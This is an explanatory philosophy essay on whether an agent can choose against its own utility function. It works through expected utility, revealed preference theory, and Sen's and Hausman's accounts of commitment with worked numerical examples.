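# Whether an agent can act against its own utility function

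## What a utility function is, and what acting against it could mean

In decision theory, the study of the reasoning behind choices, a utility function assigns numbers to outcomes, with higher numbers for those the agent prefers. An agent is anything able to deliberate and act, usually a single person. In the orthodox theory, a rational agent chooses the option with the highest number or, when the results are uncertain, the highest average number. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), the standard view is that an agent's beliefs and desires completely determine what she chooses, though not everyone accepts this. Whether an agent could choose a lower-ranked option depends on the meanings of "utility function" and "could".

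### An evening with three options

Suppose Anna has one free evening. She could go to a concert, go to a film, or stay in and do the ironing. These options make up her menu. Each option leads to an outcome, which here is the evening she would have. To prefer one option to another is to consider it more desirable or more worth choosing. Anna prefers the concert to the film and the film to the ironing, and her utilities are 10, 6 and 1. She has the money for the concert and knows that tickets are left, but she goes to the film.

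The claim that Anna took a lower-ranked option depends only on how she ranks the three evenings. Any other numbers in the same order, such as 3, 2 and 1, would represent her preferences just as well. For a finite menu, a utility function exists exactly when the agent's preferences are complete (she can compare any two options, ties allowed) and transitive (if she likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then she likes A at least as much as C).

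The ranking does have to be the right one, though. Thoma's *Decision Theory* reports a test that the philosopher James Joyce proposed for descriptions of outcomes. If the agent would strictly prefer an outcome with some circumstance to the same outcome without it, a description that omits the circumstance is incomplete. If a friend is waiting for Anna at the cinema and she cares about that, "film" is too thin a description, and the 6 may be her utility for watching a film alone. For the example to raise any difficulty, the three numbers must already take into account the friend, the ticket price, any promise she has made and any moral scruple she has. The theory allows this, since utility need not measure pleasure or self-interest. If someone would rather give money to charity than spend it on dinners, her utility for the gift is higher.

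Describing outcomes too finely also causes a problem, because an observer who may redescribe them at will can always save the claim that Anna did what she most preferred. He can simply assign an 11 to "a film on a night when there was also a concert". Thoma describes the same worry about transitivity, where an apparent cycle in someone's preferences disappears once the theorist splits one outcome into two. One remedy, which she takes from John Broome, is to add requirements of indifference, which rule out strict preferences between outcomes that it would be irrational to tell apart. Without some such limit, nobody could ever act against a utility function, but only because the theorist would rewrite the function each time.

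### Choosing when the outcome is uncertain

Anna knew what each option would bring. More often the outcome also depends on a state of the world, meaning something outside the agent's control. The expected utility of an act is then the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

EU(a) = Σₛ P(s) · u(a, s)

Here P(s) is the probability of state s, and u(a, s) is the utility of the outcome of act a in that state. This form of the formula suits cases where the act doesn't affect the probabilities of the states.

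The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of someone planning a long walk who must decide whether to bring an umbrella. The probability of rain is 0.6.

| | Rain (0.6) | No rain (0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | dry, encumbered: 5 | dry, encumbered: 5 | 5 |
| Leave it at home | wet: 0 | dry, free: 10 | 4 |

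Taking the umbrella gives 0.6 · 5 + 0.4 · 5 = 5, and leaving it gives 0.6 · 0 + 0.4 · 10 = 4. The walker should therefore take it.

Under uncertainty, the best choice depends on the sizes of the gaps between utilities as well as the order of the outcomes. Suppose that being dry and free is worth 8, being dry and encumbered 4, and being wet 2. The order is the same as before, but taking the umbrella now has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 4.4, so leaving it is now the better choice.

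The umbrella example also shows that an agent can get a worse outcome without acting against its utility function. Under the first set of numbers, if the walker takes the umbrella and the day stays dry, she gets an outcome worth 5 when she could have had one worth 10. She still acted in line with her utilities, because taking the umbrella was the better choice given what she believed. Her neighbour, who has the same utilities and beliefs, leaves his umbrella at home and gets the 10, but only because he was lucky after choosing the lower-ranked act.

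### What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved

In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used preferences over lotteries to derive numbers with meaningful gaps. A lottery here is an option that yields various prizes with known probabilities. If Anna's utilities are 10 for the concert, 6 for the film and 1 for the ironing, she is indifferent between the film for certain and a lottery with a 5/9 chance of the concert and a 4/9 chance of the ironing, since 5/9 · 10 + 4/9 · 1 = 6. If she would demand a higher chance of the concert before giving up the film, then 6 is too low.

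Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem starts from four axioms. Two are completeness and transitivity, now applied to lotteries. Continuity requires that when one prize is worse than a second and the second is worse than a third, some lottery between the worst and the best is as good as the middle one. Independence requires that if B is at least as good as A, then mixing each with the same chance of some third thing C leaves B's mixture at least as good as A's. They proved that an agent's preferences meet these four conditions if and only if there is a utility function whose expected value ranks the lotteries just as the agent does. This function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit, which is arbitrary, as with temperature scales.

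Not everyone's preferences meet the axioms. The economist Maurice Allais found a pair of choices in which many people violate independence, and one version runs as follows. Offered $2,400 for certain, or else a lottery with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing, many people take the certain sum. Offered a 33% chance of $2,500 or a 34% chance of $2,400, the same people take the 33% chance. Set the utility of getting nothing at zero. The first preference then requires 0.34 · u($2,400) to be greater than 0.33 · u($2,500), and the second requires it to be smaller. No assignment of utilities to the sums of money satisfies both. (A theorist can restore consistency by counting the regret of missing a sure thing as part of the outcome, which is the redescription strategy again.)

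Unlike Anna, these people choose the lottery they prefer each time. No expected utility function over money can represent their preferences, so they have no such function to act against. Violating the axioms is different from choosing against one's own preference, although both are called failing to maximise utility.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem connects preferences with numbers. It assumes nothing about how preferences lead to choices, and it leaves open whether anything inside the agent corresponds to the numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on expected utility records the objection that being representable by a utility function is not the same as having one. Someone whose preferences fit the axioms can also be described in other ways, including as having incoherent degrees of belief and failing to maximise expected utility. Meacham and Weisberg, in *Rejecting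 Representationalism*, conclude that theorems of this kind cannot establish what an agent's degrees of belief and utilities are. If they are right, we have to say separately what makes a utility function Anna's.

### Three readings of "its utility function"

On one view, a utility function is a summary of what the agent chooses. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, call this view behaviourism, on which preferences and utilities only re-describe patterns of behaviour. Revealed preference, an established approach in economics, infers utility from choice. Suppose an observer has watched Anna for a year and written down utilities of 10, 6 and 1. If she then goes to the film when the concert is available, his record is wrong. On this reading, she has no ranking behind the record to act against. The observer can correct the numbers, or he can keep them as an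 account of what she usually does and note an exception.

Dietrich and List themselves defend the opposite view, mentalism, on which utilities represent real mental states that help to cause choices. They compare these states to electrons, which nobody sees directly but physicists accept because their best theories posit them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on decision theory, most philosophers and decision theorists likewise take preference to be a judgement that explains choice and is distinct from it. If the two are distinct, a person can judge one option better and choose another. Anna may still judge the concert better while she pays for the film, moved by habit, tiredness or a principle that her ranking does not contain. Taking the 6 is then a conflict within the agent, and weakness of will is the best-known kind.

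It is less clear how much conflict this reading can tolerate. Dietrich and List describe preferences as states whose role is to motivate action, and functionalists hold that a state's role is all that makes it the mental state it is. One evening at the cinema poses no problem for that view. But suppose Anna had ranked concerts above films all her life and had never gone to a concert when she could see a film instead. A functionalist would have good reason to doubt that the ranking was her preference, however sincerely she claimed it was.

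On the third reading, the utility function belongs to a procedure. Someone draws up a table like the one for the umbrella, fills in the numbers, does the sums and picks the row with the largest total. If the procedure ends with the 6 although the 10 was in the table, something went wrong between the table and the act. The fault could be a slip in the arithmetic, a row left out of the final comparison, or a result that nobody carried out, and it need not involve any struggle. If Anna finishes the sums correctly, closes the notebook and goes to the film anyway, the calculation was sound. We would still have to explain why she set it aside, which is a question about her state of mind.

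Few people decide this way, and expected utility theory does not require them to. Thoma distinguishes using the theory to guide one's own decisions from using it to judge whether an act was rational. An act can be rational by the theory's standard even if the agent never calculated anything. If most people are poor at estimating expected utilities and do better with simple rules of thumb, the theory might be a good standard for judging acts but a bad guide to choosing them. So a person's choices fitting the formula is weak evidence that she computes it.

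An agent can also calculate correctly and still choose a lower-ranked option, because the full table for any real decision would be enormous and people work with coarse versions of it. Suppose Anna's table for the evening had no column for a delayed train, which would spoil the concert, and she would have chosen differently if it had. She maximised the quantity she computed, but her choice ranks lower once everything she cares about is counted. Whether she acted against "her utility function" depends on whether the phrase means the numbers in her notebook or the preferences they were supposed to capture.

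### Two questions about "could"

Suppose now that Anna had gone to the concert, as her ranking would lead one to expect. Could she have gone to the film?

A rational agent, by definition, chooses what ranks highest, but this does not show that Anna, who is rational, cannot choose the film. It implies only that she would not count as rational if she did. Similarly, no vegetarian eats steak, by definition, yet a vegetarian in a restaurant may be able to order one and eat it. She would then stop being a vegetarian. Expected utility theory, in the form that matters here, is a theory of how people should choose, so it can imply that the concert is the right choice without implying that Anna is unable to choose the film.

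Whether Anna could have chosen otherwise is a different question from whether she could have done so with the same utilities and beliefs. Someone may answer yes to the first question because she might have gone to the cinema if she had been in the mood for a film, or had believed that the concert was sold out. In those cases her utilities or beliefs would be different and she would still be choosing what ranks highest, so she would not be acting against her utility function.

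The stricter question is whether Anna could have chosen differently with the 10, the 6, the 1 and all her beliefs unchanged. A yes to this question implies a yes to the plain one, but not the reverse. If beliefs and desires completely determine choice, as the standard view holds, the answer to the stricter question is no, except perhaps when two options tie for first place. Someone who accepts that view can still say that Anna could have chosen otherwise, if he means only that she would have done so had she wanted to.

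Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens later. It differs from the claim that preferences fix choices. In a deterministic world, earlier causes could produce a twitch or a lapse of attention that sends Anna to the film against her ranking. Her preferences might also settle every choice she makes even if some events happen by chance. Determinism bears on both the plain question and the stricter one, because if it is true, the laws and the state of the world long before Anna was born already fixed where she would spend the evening.

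Compatibilists hold that free will can exist even if determinism is true, and incompatibilists hold that it cannot. Neither view includes a claim about whether determinism is true. An incompatibilist may believe that people have free will and conclude that the world is not deterministic, or believe that the world is deterministic and conclude that nobody has free will. Philosophers on both sides have argued at length about whether an agent in Anna's position can do otherwise.

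A version of the problem also arises in decision theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on expected utility lists as a starting assumption that no state of the world rules out any act. The assumption is harmless when the states are rain and no rain, since a walker can take or leave an umbrella in either. But if determinism is true, a state that specified the whole past and all the laws of nature would be compatible with only one act.

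## When utility is read off from choices

An observer who treats a utility function as a summary of Anna's choices has to build it from those choices. Economists do this with revealed preference theory, which began with a 1938 paper by Paul Samuelson. According to Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, Samuelson wanted to remove utility from economics and replace it with conditions on what people visibly choose, mainly because most economists believed that nobody could measure utility.

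### From choices to a ranking

The method starts from a choice function, a rule that gives the option the agent would take from each menu. Here is one for Anna's three evenings.

| Menu | Anna takes |
|---|---|
| concert, film | concert |
| film, ironing | film |
| concert, ironing | concert |
| concert, film, ironing | concert |

The observer can give each evening one point for every other evening it beats when the two are the only options. The concert gets 2 points, the film 1 and the ironing 0. These numbers have the same order as the original 10, 6 and 1, and the observer never had to ask Anna what she wanted.

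The scoring works because Anna's choices are consistent. If she ever takes x from a menu that contains y, she never takes y from a menu that contains x. This is the weak axiom of revealed preference for an agent who always takes exactly one option. If an agent's choices from every menu of a finite set of options meet this condition, the options can be ranked so that the agent always chooses the highest-ranked one on the menu.

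To prove this, suppose her choices from pairs went in a circle, with x over y, y over z and z over x. She has to take something from {x, y, z}. If she takes x, she breaks the condition, because z was available and she took z from {x, z}. Taking y or z breaks it in the same way. So there are no circles, and her choices from pairs form a ranking. Her choice from a larger menu must be the top of that ranking, because if she takes x from a menu containing y, the condition forbids her to take y from {x, y}, so x ranks above y.

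Samuelson was thinking of shoppers, whose menus depend on prices and income. Suppose a shopper has $9 a week for food. In the first week apples cost $1 and loaves $2, and she buys one apple and four loaves. In the second week apples cost $2 and loaves $1, and she buys four apples and one loaf. Each week she spends all $9, although the basket she bought in the other week would have cost only $6, leaving $3 for more food. No utility function that rises with the amount of food makes both purchases best.

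Samuelson's condition was too weak to yield everything economists had derived from utility. Hendrik Houthakker solved this in 1950 with a stronger condition that also excludes longer circles, and in 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to construct a utility function from a finite record of purchases. As Beck notes, a programme meant to eliminate utility supplied the tools for deriving it. Economists now use those tools to estimate a utility function from observed choices and to predict choices from new menus.

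### Why one choice cannot go against the ranking

Someone can use these tools without holding that preferences are nothing more than patterns in choice. Beck distinguishes that claim from both the tools and the view that choices are the only evidence economists should consider. If Anna's choices are only evidence of her preferences, an observer can be wrong about what she prefers, but if her preferences are her choices, then going to the film when she could have gone to the concert is all it takes for her to have preferred it. A single choice from a single menu always fits some ranking, since the observer can put whatever she chose at the top.

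Two choices can conflict. Suppose an agent takes the apple from {apple, banana} but the banana from {apple, banana, coconut}. The first choice requires u(apple) > u(banana) and the second requires u(banana) > u(apple), so no single ranking of the fruits fits both.

Indifference between the apple and the banana would explain both choices, but an observer can test for it. Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, suggests asking whether the agent would have chosen the same way if the chosen option had been slightly less convenient. If the agent would have crossed the room for the apple the first time and for the banana the second, he was not indifferent either time.

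If an agent chooses an apple over a banana and later chooses the banana over the apple, an observer who identifies preferences with choices has no grounds for saying which choice went against the agent's utility function. Even if the agent had chosen the apple ninety-nine times, calling the banana an exception would only describe how often he chose each fruit. The observer could also say that the agent's tastes changed between the two choices, or that "apple" and "banana" were the wrong descriptions of the options.

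### The last apple in the bowl

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen gave an example where the problem clearly lies in the descriptions. A dinner guest sees one apple left in the bowl and takes nothing, because it would be rude to take the last one. Had there been two apples, she would have taken one. If x is taking nothing, y is taking that apple and z is taking a second one, she chooses x from {x, y} but y from {x, y, z}. She breaks the same condition as the agent with the banana, yet her behaviour makes sense. Her choices are menu-dependent, meaning that her choice between x and y depends on what else is available.

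The observer can restore consistency by splitting y into two options. Both choices then fit a single ranking, in which taking an apple and leaving one behind ranks above taking nothing, which ranks above taking the last apple.

If nothing limits such splitting, however, the claim that an agent has a ranking loses its testable content. With three fruits, we can count how much is lost. Four menus have more than one fruit: the three pairs and the full set. A choice function picks one of two fruits from each pair and one of three from the full set, so there are 2 · 2 · 2 · 3 = 24 choice functions. Only six of them fit a ranking without ties, because three fruits have only six such orderings. The claim that an agent ranks the fruits without ties therefore rules out the other 18 patterns of choice, and observing any of them would refute it.

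Now suppose the observer labels every fruit with the menu it came from, so that "an apple when the alternative was a banana" differs from "an apple when there was also a coconut". No labelled fruit appears on two menus. The consistency condition only restricts choices from menus that share options, so it no longer rules anything out, and all 24 patterns fit. The observer also can no longer predict what the agent will choose, because its choice from one menu has no bearing on its choice from any other.

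Explaining the choices of Sen's guest requires a much smaller change to how her options are described. The distinction between the last one and one of several applies to pears and biscuits as well as apples, so an observer who uses it can predict that she will leave the last biscuit on the plate, and he is wrong about her preferences if she eats it.

Labelling options by menu causes a further problem for expected utility theory. Wedgwood, in *Must rational intentions maximize utility?*, takes from John Broome the case of someone choosing between a career in the army and a career in the church. The careers are so different that neither seems better, and a rational person might regard both as eligible. If a third option is added, the same army career with $500 more in salary, the original army career is no longer eligible because the better-paid version is preferable, but the church still is.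 So the person ranks the church above the original army career when all three options are available, but not when only those two are.

A theorist could respond that an army career with a better-paid alternative is a different outcome from an army career without one. But von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem needs the same outcome to appear in many lotteries. Anna's 6 for the film depended on a lottery between the same concert and the same ironing that she had already ranked. If every menu creates new outcomes, the comparisons that fix the numbers do not exist. Wedgwood concludes that labelling outcomes this way is fatal for anyone who takes utility to be only a way to model a preference ranking.

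### Every policy maximises something

The most extreme redescription lets utility depend on everything that has happened to the agent and everything it has done. Call a complete sequence of this kind a history, and suppose that it has a finite number of steps. A deterministic policy is a rule that fixes the agent's next act for every possible history so far. For any such policy π, define a utility function over complete histories:

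u(h) = 1 if every act in h is the one that π prescribes at that point, and u(h) = 0 otherwise.

The policy π maximises the expected value of this function. If the agent follows π, each of its acts is the one that π prescribes, whatever the world does, so the resulting history has a utility of 1. The expected utility of π is therefore 1, and no policy can do better because no history has a utility above 1. A policy that departs from π at some point with probability p has an expected utility of 1 − p.

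(There is an even cheaper function that π maximises, which assigns 0 to every history. But every other policy maximises that function too, whereas u ranks π above any policy that might depart from it.)

The proof covers the agent who took the apple and then the banana. It also covers an agent who pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another penny to swap the banana for a coconut, and a third to swap the coconut for an apple. This agent ends up with the fruit it started with and three fewer pennies, but its policy maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to exactly this history. A stone also maximises a utility function, if we count lying still as its policy.

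We therefore learn nothing about an agent from the claim that it maximises some utility function. The claim becomes informative when someone restricts the form of the function. Suppose utility may depend only on the fruit and money the agent ends up with, and must rise with money. Then the agent who pays for the three swaps maximises no permitted function, because its choices would require an apple and three fewer pennies to be better than an apple and the full sum. A theorist could instead require a single function, defined on outcomes alone, to fit what the agent does in many different situations. Restrictions like these are substantive claims about the agent that its behaviour can refute.

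Whether an agent can act against its utility function also depends on when the observer writes the function down. If he constructs u from the policy an agent has on Monday, and the agent abandons that policy on Tuesday, the resulting history has a utility of 0, so the agent has acted against u. This is impossible only if the observer fits the function to the agent's actions after the agent has taken them.

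### Choices made on false beliefs

Even with a fixed and sensible list of outcomes, an observer cannot infer an agent's preferences from its choices without knowing what the agent believes. Beck illustrates this with Thoma's example of Sam, who eats a spoonful of wasabi paste because he thinks it is avocado cream. Suppose Sam's utilities are 5 for avocado, 0 for eating nothing and −10 for wasabi, and he is 95% sure the paste is avocado. Eating it has an expected utility of 0.95 · 5 + 0.05 · (−10) = 4.25, which is more than the 0 from eating nothing.

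An observer who knows what is in the bowl records that Sam chose wasabi over nothing, and infers that wasabi has the higher utility for him. The next day someone labels the bowl and Sam refuses it. The record is now inconsistent, although Sam's utilities never changed and he maximised expected utility both times. From the first spoonful alone, the observer could not have distinguished Sam from someone who loves wasabi and knew what he was eating.

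The philosopher Daniel Hausman and others take cases like this to show that preferences cannot be choices. If they were, we could identify preferences from choices alone. Hausman thinks a preference is a mental state that leads to a choice only in combination with beliefs.

Thoma (2020, *In defence of revealed preference theory*) accepts that beliefs matter but denies that this defeats the theory. She proposes a limited mentalism, which applies only to how the observer describes the agent's options. A preference is still a choice, but the options are the ones the agent believed she had. The observer should therefore describe Sam as choosing avocado cream over nothing. Similarly, if Anna goes to the film because a website has wrongly told her that the concert is sold out, her menu was {film, ironing} and her choice reveals no preference between the film and the concert.

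Hausman has replied that Thoma's proposal has an awkward consequence. Suppose Anna's friend also goes to the film, knowing that the concert has tickets left. The two women walk into the same cinema at the same time, but under the proposal they have made different choices, which nobody could tell by watching them. Thoma can accept this, since she does not defend Samuelson's hope of an economics based only on what people can observe. She holds that economists can take account of beliefs and still leave aside the agent's motives.

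Beck doubts that they can. On his account of Thoma's proposal, an observer must include a feature in an option's description whenever the agent would choose differently if she believed the feature was absent. But the obvious reason a feature would change her choice is that she cares about it, so Beck concludes that the observer is using information about preferences under another name. This seems too quick, since the observer could find out which features matter by changing what the agent believes and watching what she chooses, without learning why they matter. He could discover that Sen's guest won't take an apple if it is the last one, without knowing whether politeness or superstition stops her. Still, he would be learning what she is sensitive to, which is hard to describe as information about her beliefs alone.

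### Whether a summary can explain or guide choice

If preferring the film is the same thing as choosing it, then "Anna chose the film because she preferred it" means that she chose it because she chose it. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, discusses this charge of circularity, along with the complaint that a summary of choices cannot give their causes. She answers that explanation can consist in unification, where we understand one choice by seeing how it fits with many others. The economist Ian Little defended a similar idea in 1949, in a passage Thoma quotes. He compared an agent's preferences to a map of England, which explains the terrain even though the map-maker had only the terrain to work from. The comparison is fair, but it also suggests a limit to this kind of explanation, since a map doesn't show why a road was built where it is.

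Beck illustrates the limit with another of Thoma's examples. She drinks coffee most mornings because she prefers the taste, but drinks tea before an important meeting to calm her nerves. Suppose an observer sees her only on mornings without such a meeting. A utility function that always ranks coffee above tea summarises his observations perfectly, but it is wrong as an account of whatever produces her choices, because she will drink tea on the morning of an important meeting.

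A defender of the behavioural view can respond that preferences include what an agent would choose, not just what she has chosen. Thoma would choose tea before a meeting, so the observer's function misstates her preferences on this view too. Hausman objects that a hypothetical choice is not a choice. Saying that she would take the tea attributes to her a present disposition to take it if she believed she had a meeting, and he regards such a disposition as a mental preference. Both sides thus accept that something about the agent persists between her choices, but disagree about whether to call it a mental state.

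Hausman also argues that people have preferences about things they never get to choose. A voter chooses a ballot paper because of her preference about who wins the election, but the winner is not up to her. Similarly, a player's best first move in a game depends on how she ranks the outcomes her opponent will then choose between.

Thoma can defend the behavioural view without denying that people have minds. She thinks everyday explanations mention simple attitudes, such as wanting to stay calm, but a workable utility function needs much more detailed options. One might be drinking tea on a morning with a meeting, when there is enough left for her flatmate and she isn't running late. People rarely form an attitude to anything so specific, so treating the function as a list of mental states credits them with attitudes they may not have. The behavioural reading also covers habit, impulse and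 careful deliberation, as well as the rats and pigeons whose choices researchers have modelled this way. Beck replies that functionalism is just as general. A functionalist can count the whole mechanism that produces coffee on some mornings and tea on others as the preference, even if the agent is aware of only part of it.

None of this helps someone who is still deciding. If Anna's preference is whatever she goes on to choose, she can't know which evening she prefers until she has chosen. Predicting her choice from her past behaviour would not help much either, since usually going to concerts is not in itself a reason to go to this one.

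Wedgwood argues against the idea that preferences are the final standard for rational choice. He asks in passing why we should follow our preferences if we are able to resist them. His main argument is that nothing we ordinarily call a preference has the properties that utility theory requires. Likings are partial and often conflict, as when someone is both drawn to a long and difficult book and put off by it. Choices are menu-dependent, as the example of the army and the church showed.

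The remaining possibility is that preferences are judgements about which option is better. Suppose Anna is 51% confident that the concert would be better than the film by 1 unit, and 49% confident that the film would be better by 100. She thinks the concert is more likely to be better, yet it would be rational to choose the film. To get the right answer, we have to say she prefers the option with the higher expected goodness. But then her beliefs about goodness already determine which choice is rational, and Wedgwood concludes that preference and utility are redundant.

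He proposes instead that rational choices maximise expected "choiceworthiness", which is also menu-dependent. The church is more choiceworthy than the original army career only when the better-paid army career is available. He can allow this because he does not derive choiceworthiness from preferences, so he does not need a theorem to show that it exists. However, he leaves most of the work of explaining what choiceworthiness is for the future. He also grants that reading preferences off from behaviour may be useful in economics, so his argument does little to challenge Thoma's view of economic models.

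Even if we reject revealed preference, Anna may still be unable to choose against her ranking. Hausman rejects revealed preference, but he takes preferences to be total, meaning that they already include everything the agent counts for or against each option. Beck observes that an agent cannot choose against total preferences either.

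## Commitment: choosing against one's own ranking on purpose

Amartya Sen, who came up with the example of the dinner guest and the last apple, thinks people sometimes choose against their own rankings deliberately and for good reasons. This differs from weakness of will, in which someone gives in to an option she judges worse. The person in Sen's cases knows which option she prefers but takes another because she thinks it is right.

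*Rational Fools* (Sen 1977), based on a 1976 lecture at Oxford, starts from the economist Francis Edgeworth's 1881 claim that self-interest alone moves every agent. Edgeworth doubted that this was true of most people, so Sen asks why economists went on assuming it. One reason is that they can make it true by definition, by inferring a person's utility from her choices and then treating it as her interest. Egoists and altruists both maximise their own utility in this sense, as long as their choices are consistent. Sen calls this "definitional egoism". He objects that a choice may be a compromise between several considerations, and the person's own welfare may be only one of them.

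### Sympathy and commitment

Sen distinguishes two ways concern for others can affect what someone does. Suppose a woman learns that the police in another country torture prisoners. If the news makes her ill, Sen calls her concern sympathy, and helping the prisoners would make her feel better too. If the news makes her no worse off, but she thinks torture is wrong and is ready to do something to stop it, Sen calls her concern commitment.

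He illustrates the difference with two boys who find a large apple and a small one. One boy lets his friend choose, then complains that it is unfair when the friend takes the large apple. The friend asks which apple he would have taken. The boy says the small one, and the friend points out that he has it. If the boy would have taken the small apple out of sympathy, because his friend's pleasure pleased him, he has lost nothing. His anger suggests that he wanted the large one and would have left it because he thought he ought to.

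A committed act can also benefit the person who does it. Sen still counts it as commitment if she would have done it even if it were not best for her.

None of this conflicts with utility maximisation yet, because a utility function need not measure welfare. The woman may rank a world with less torture above a world with more. In *Goals, Commitment, and Identity* (1985), Sen therefore separated three assumptions that economists tended to treat as one: that a person's welfare depends only on what she herself consumes, that her own welfare is her only goal, and that each of her choices serves her own goals. Sympathy conflicts only with the first. A campaigner against torture who sleeps well departs from the second, because she has a goal other than her own welfare, but her choices may still serve her goals. In *Why Exactly Is Commitment Important for Rationality?* (2005), Sen holds that people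 can depart from the third too, by following rules that go beyond pursuing their own goals, even if those goals include concern for others.

In *Construing Sen on Commitment* (2005), the philosopher Philip Pettit named two kinds of commitment. Goal-modifying commitment changes the agent's goals. In goal-displacing commitment, she keeps her goals but sets them aside and acts on something else, such as another person's goal. Utility maximisation, in its minimal form, requires only that an agent do what best serves her goals, whatever they are, given her beliefs. Goal-modifying commitment meets this requirement, since the agent maximises her new utility function, but goal-displacing commitment violates it.

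### Two players and two dollars

Suppose Anna and a stranger called Ben each have $2. Each can keep the money or give away $1, which an organiser doubles and hands to the other player. They decide at the same time and will never meet again.

| | Ben gives | Ben keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Anna gives | Anna $3, Ben $3 | Anna $1, Ben $4 |
| Anna keeps | Anna $4, Ben $1 | Anna $2, Ben $2 |

Assume for now that each player cares only about their own money, so the dollar amounts can serve as utilities. Giving costs Anna $1 whatever Ben does, and Ben's gift is worth $2 to her whether or not she gives. Ben is in the same position. If each chooses the option they rank higher, both keep their money and end up with $2, but each would have had $3 if both had given. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

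Sympathy can remove the dilemma. Suppose Anna's utility is her own money plus k times Ben's. If Ben gives, her utility is 3 + 3k for giving and 4 + k for keeping. If Ben keeps, it is 1 + 4k for giving and 2 + 2k for keeping. When k is greater than 1/2, giving ranks higher in both cases, so she gives. Goal-modifying commitment can also remove the dilemma. Suppose Anna comes to care about doing her share, and this adds 1.5 to her utility whenever she gives. She then gets 4.5 for giving and 4 for keeping if Ben gives, and 2.5 for giving and 2 for keeping if he keeps.

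Goal-displacing commitment doesn't change the agent's original utilities. Anna still ranks keeping above giving, but she gives, acting as if she had some other ranking. The table shows her real ranking next to two such "as if" rankings that Sen discussed. The numbers in the two "as if" columns show only the order of the options.

| Outcome | Anna's real ranking | As if she always preferred to give | As if she preferred to give when Ben does |
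|---|---|---|---|
| Both give | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Anna keeps, Ben gives | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Anna gives, Ben keeps | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Both keep | 2 | 1 | 2 |

If both players act as if they always preferred to give, each gets 3 instead of 2 on their real ranking. Under the ranking in the last column, Anna gives only if she trusts Ben enough to give too. If we treat that column's numbers as utilities and Ben gives with probability p, her expected utility is 4p + 1(1 − p) from giving and 3p + 2(1 − p) from keeping, so she gives only if p is above 1/2.

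In *Conclusion*, the closing chapter of his book on Sen, Peacock observes that Sen describes acting on an "as if" ranking in much the same terms as making choices that do not follow the agent's own goals. Someone who saw only the choices would take the "as if" ranking for the real one. But any pattern of behaviour fits some utility function, so the fit does not show that the ranking is the agent's own.

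Anna's own gift costs her a dollar, and her whole gain comes from Ben's, so she isn't giving as a clever way to get her 3. If she had kept her money while Ben gave, she would have had 4. Giving is therefore never the better choice by her real ranking, even though both players do better by their real rankings if both ignore them. If giving is reasonable, the reason must come from something other than her ranking. *Why Exactly Is Commitment Important for Rationality?* locates it in social life, which gives people possible reasons to consider other people's goals as well as their own.

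### Hausman's reply

Daniel Hausman denies that Anna's real ranking is the one in the table. His *Constraints and Counterpreferential Choice* (2011) argues that economists explain choices by preferences and beliefs, so everything that influences an action, from plans and passions to whims and temptations, must do so through one or the other. Preferences in this sense are total, meaning that they take into account everything that matters to the agent. A ranking of options by Jill's enjoyment, or by the benefit to her uncle, is only partial unless nothing else matters to her.

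In *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, Hausman (2023) derives this from an axiom he calls choice determination: if an agent knows which options are open to her and chooses x, she prefers no other open option to x. Preferences could not determine choices if they left out something that influences choices, such as a moral commitment. A total preference must include every influence on choice other than beliefs and constraints, but it does not have to be wise or well considered, and parts of it may rest on a whim.

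Commitment then helps determine preference. If Anna gives because she thinks she should, her total ranking already places giving higher for that reason, and the dollar amounts were never her utilities. Hausman agrees with the game theorist Ken Binmore that people who cooperate in what looks like a prisoner's dilemma are either irrational or playing a different game.

In *Preferences as total subjective comparative evaluations*, Lehtinen (2013) describes how Hausman applies this to an example of Sen's. A man on a plane lowers his window shade so that the passenger beside him can play a silly computer game. Sen regards the man's courtesy as a self-imposed constraint that leads him to act against his preference. Hausman replies that it is not a real constraint, since the man could still leave the shade up. If the man accepts norms of courtesy that rule out leaving it up, then lowering it is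 what he most prefers, and an observer who thinks otherwise has misdescribed his options.

Lehtinen finds it implausible that the man preferred to lower the shade. The man, unlike an observer, is not mistaken about his options. Lehtinen thinks Hausman's argument will persuade only people who already take preferences to be total. This is a fair criticism of the example, but Hausman can admit that the man would not ordinarily say he preferred the shade down.

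His main reason for total preferences is that economists need to predict choices. He asks what would determine a choice if preferences and beliefs left it open. Lehtinen suggests an answer Sen could give. Besides the players' utilities and beliefs, game theorists need a solution concept, a rule for working out what the players will do. The usual rule has each player make the best reply to what the other does, and it leads Anna and Ben to keep their money. Another rule might have each player choose the act that would be best for both if both chose it. This rule leads them to give, even though their utilities are still 3, 1, 4 and 2. Commitment would then help to determine the choice without being a belief or a preference.

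Lehtinen says it would be hard to formalise such a rule for other games or to say when it applies. He also agrees with Hausman that the utilities in a game should include everything that motivates the players. Still, his suggestion shows that prediction does not strictly require every motive to go into the ranking.

### Pettit's objection

Pettit accepts that people can adopt new goals for the sake of others, but he doubts that anyone can act intentionally without serving some goal of her own. This objection does not depend on what economists need. If the man on the plane lowers the shade on purpose, he may want the other passenger to see the screen, or he may want to behave politely. Whatever he is trying to do is one of his goals, at least for the moment. On this view, the commitment that looked goal-displacing is goal-modifying.

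One possible answer is that the man does not share the other passenger's goal. If the laptop's battery died, someone who wanted the game to continue might offer a charger, while Sen's man might be glad to raise the shade again. But Pettit can reply that the man's goal is courtesy or, if he does not look for further chances to be courteous, that his goal is just to avoid refusing this request. A goal in this sense is just whatever an intentional act aims at, and it is hard to deny that every intentional act has one.

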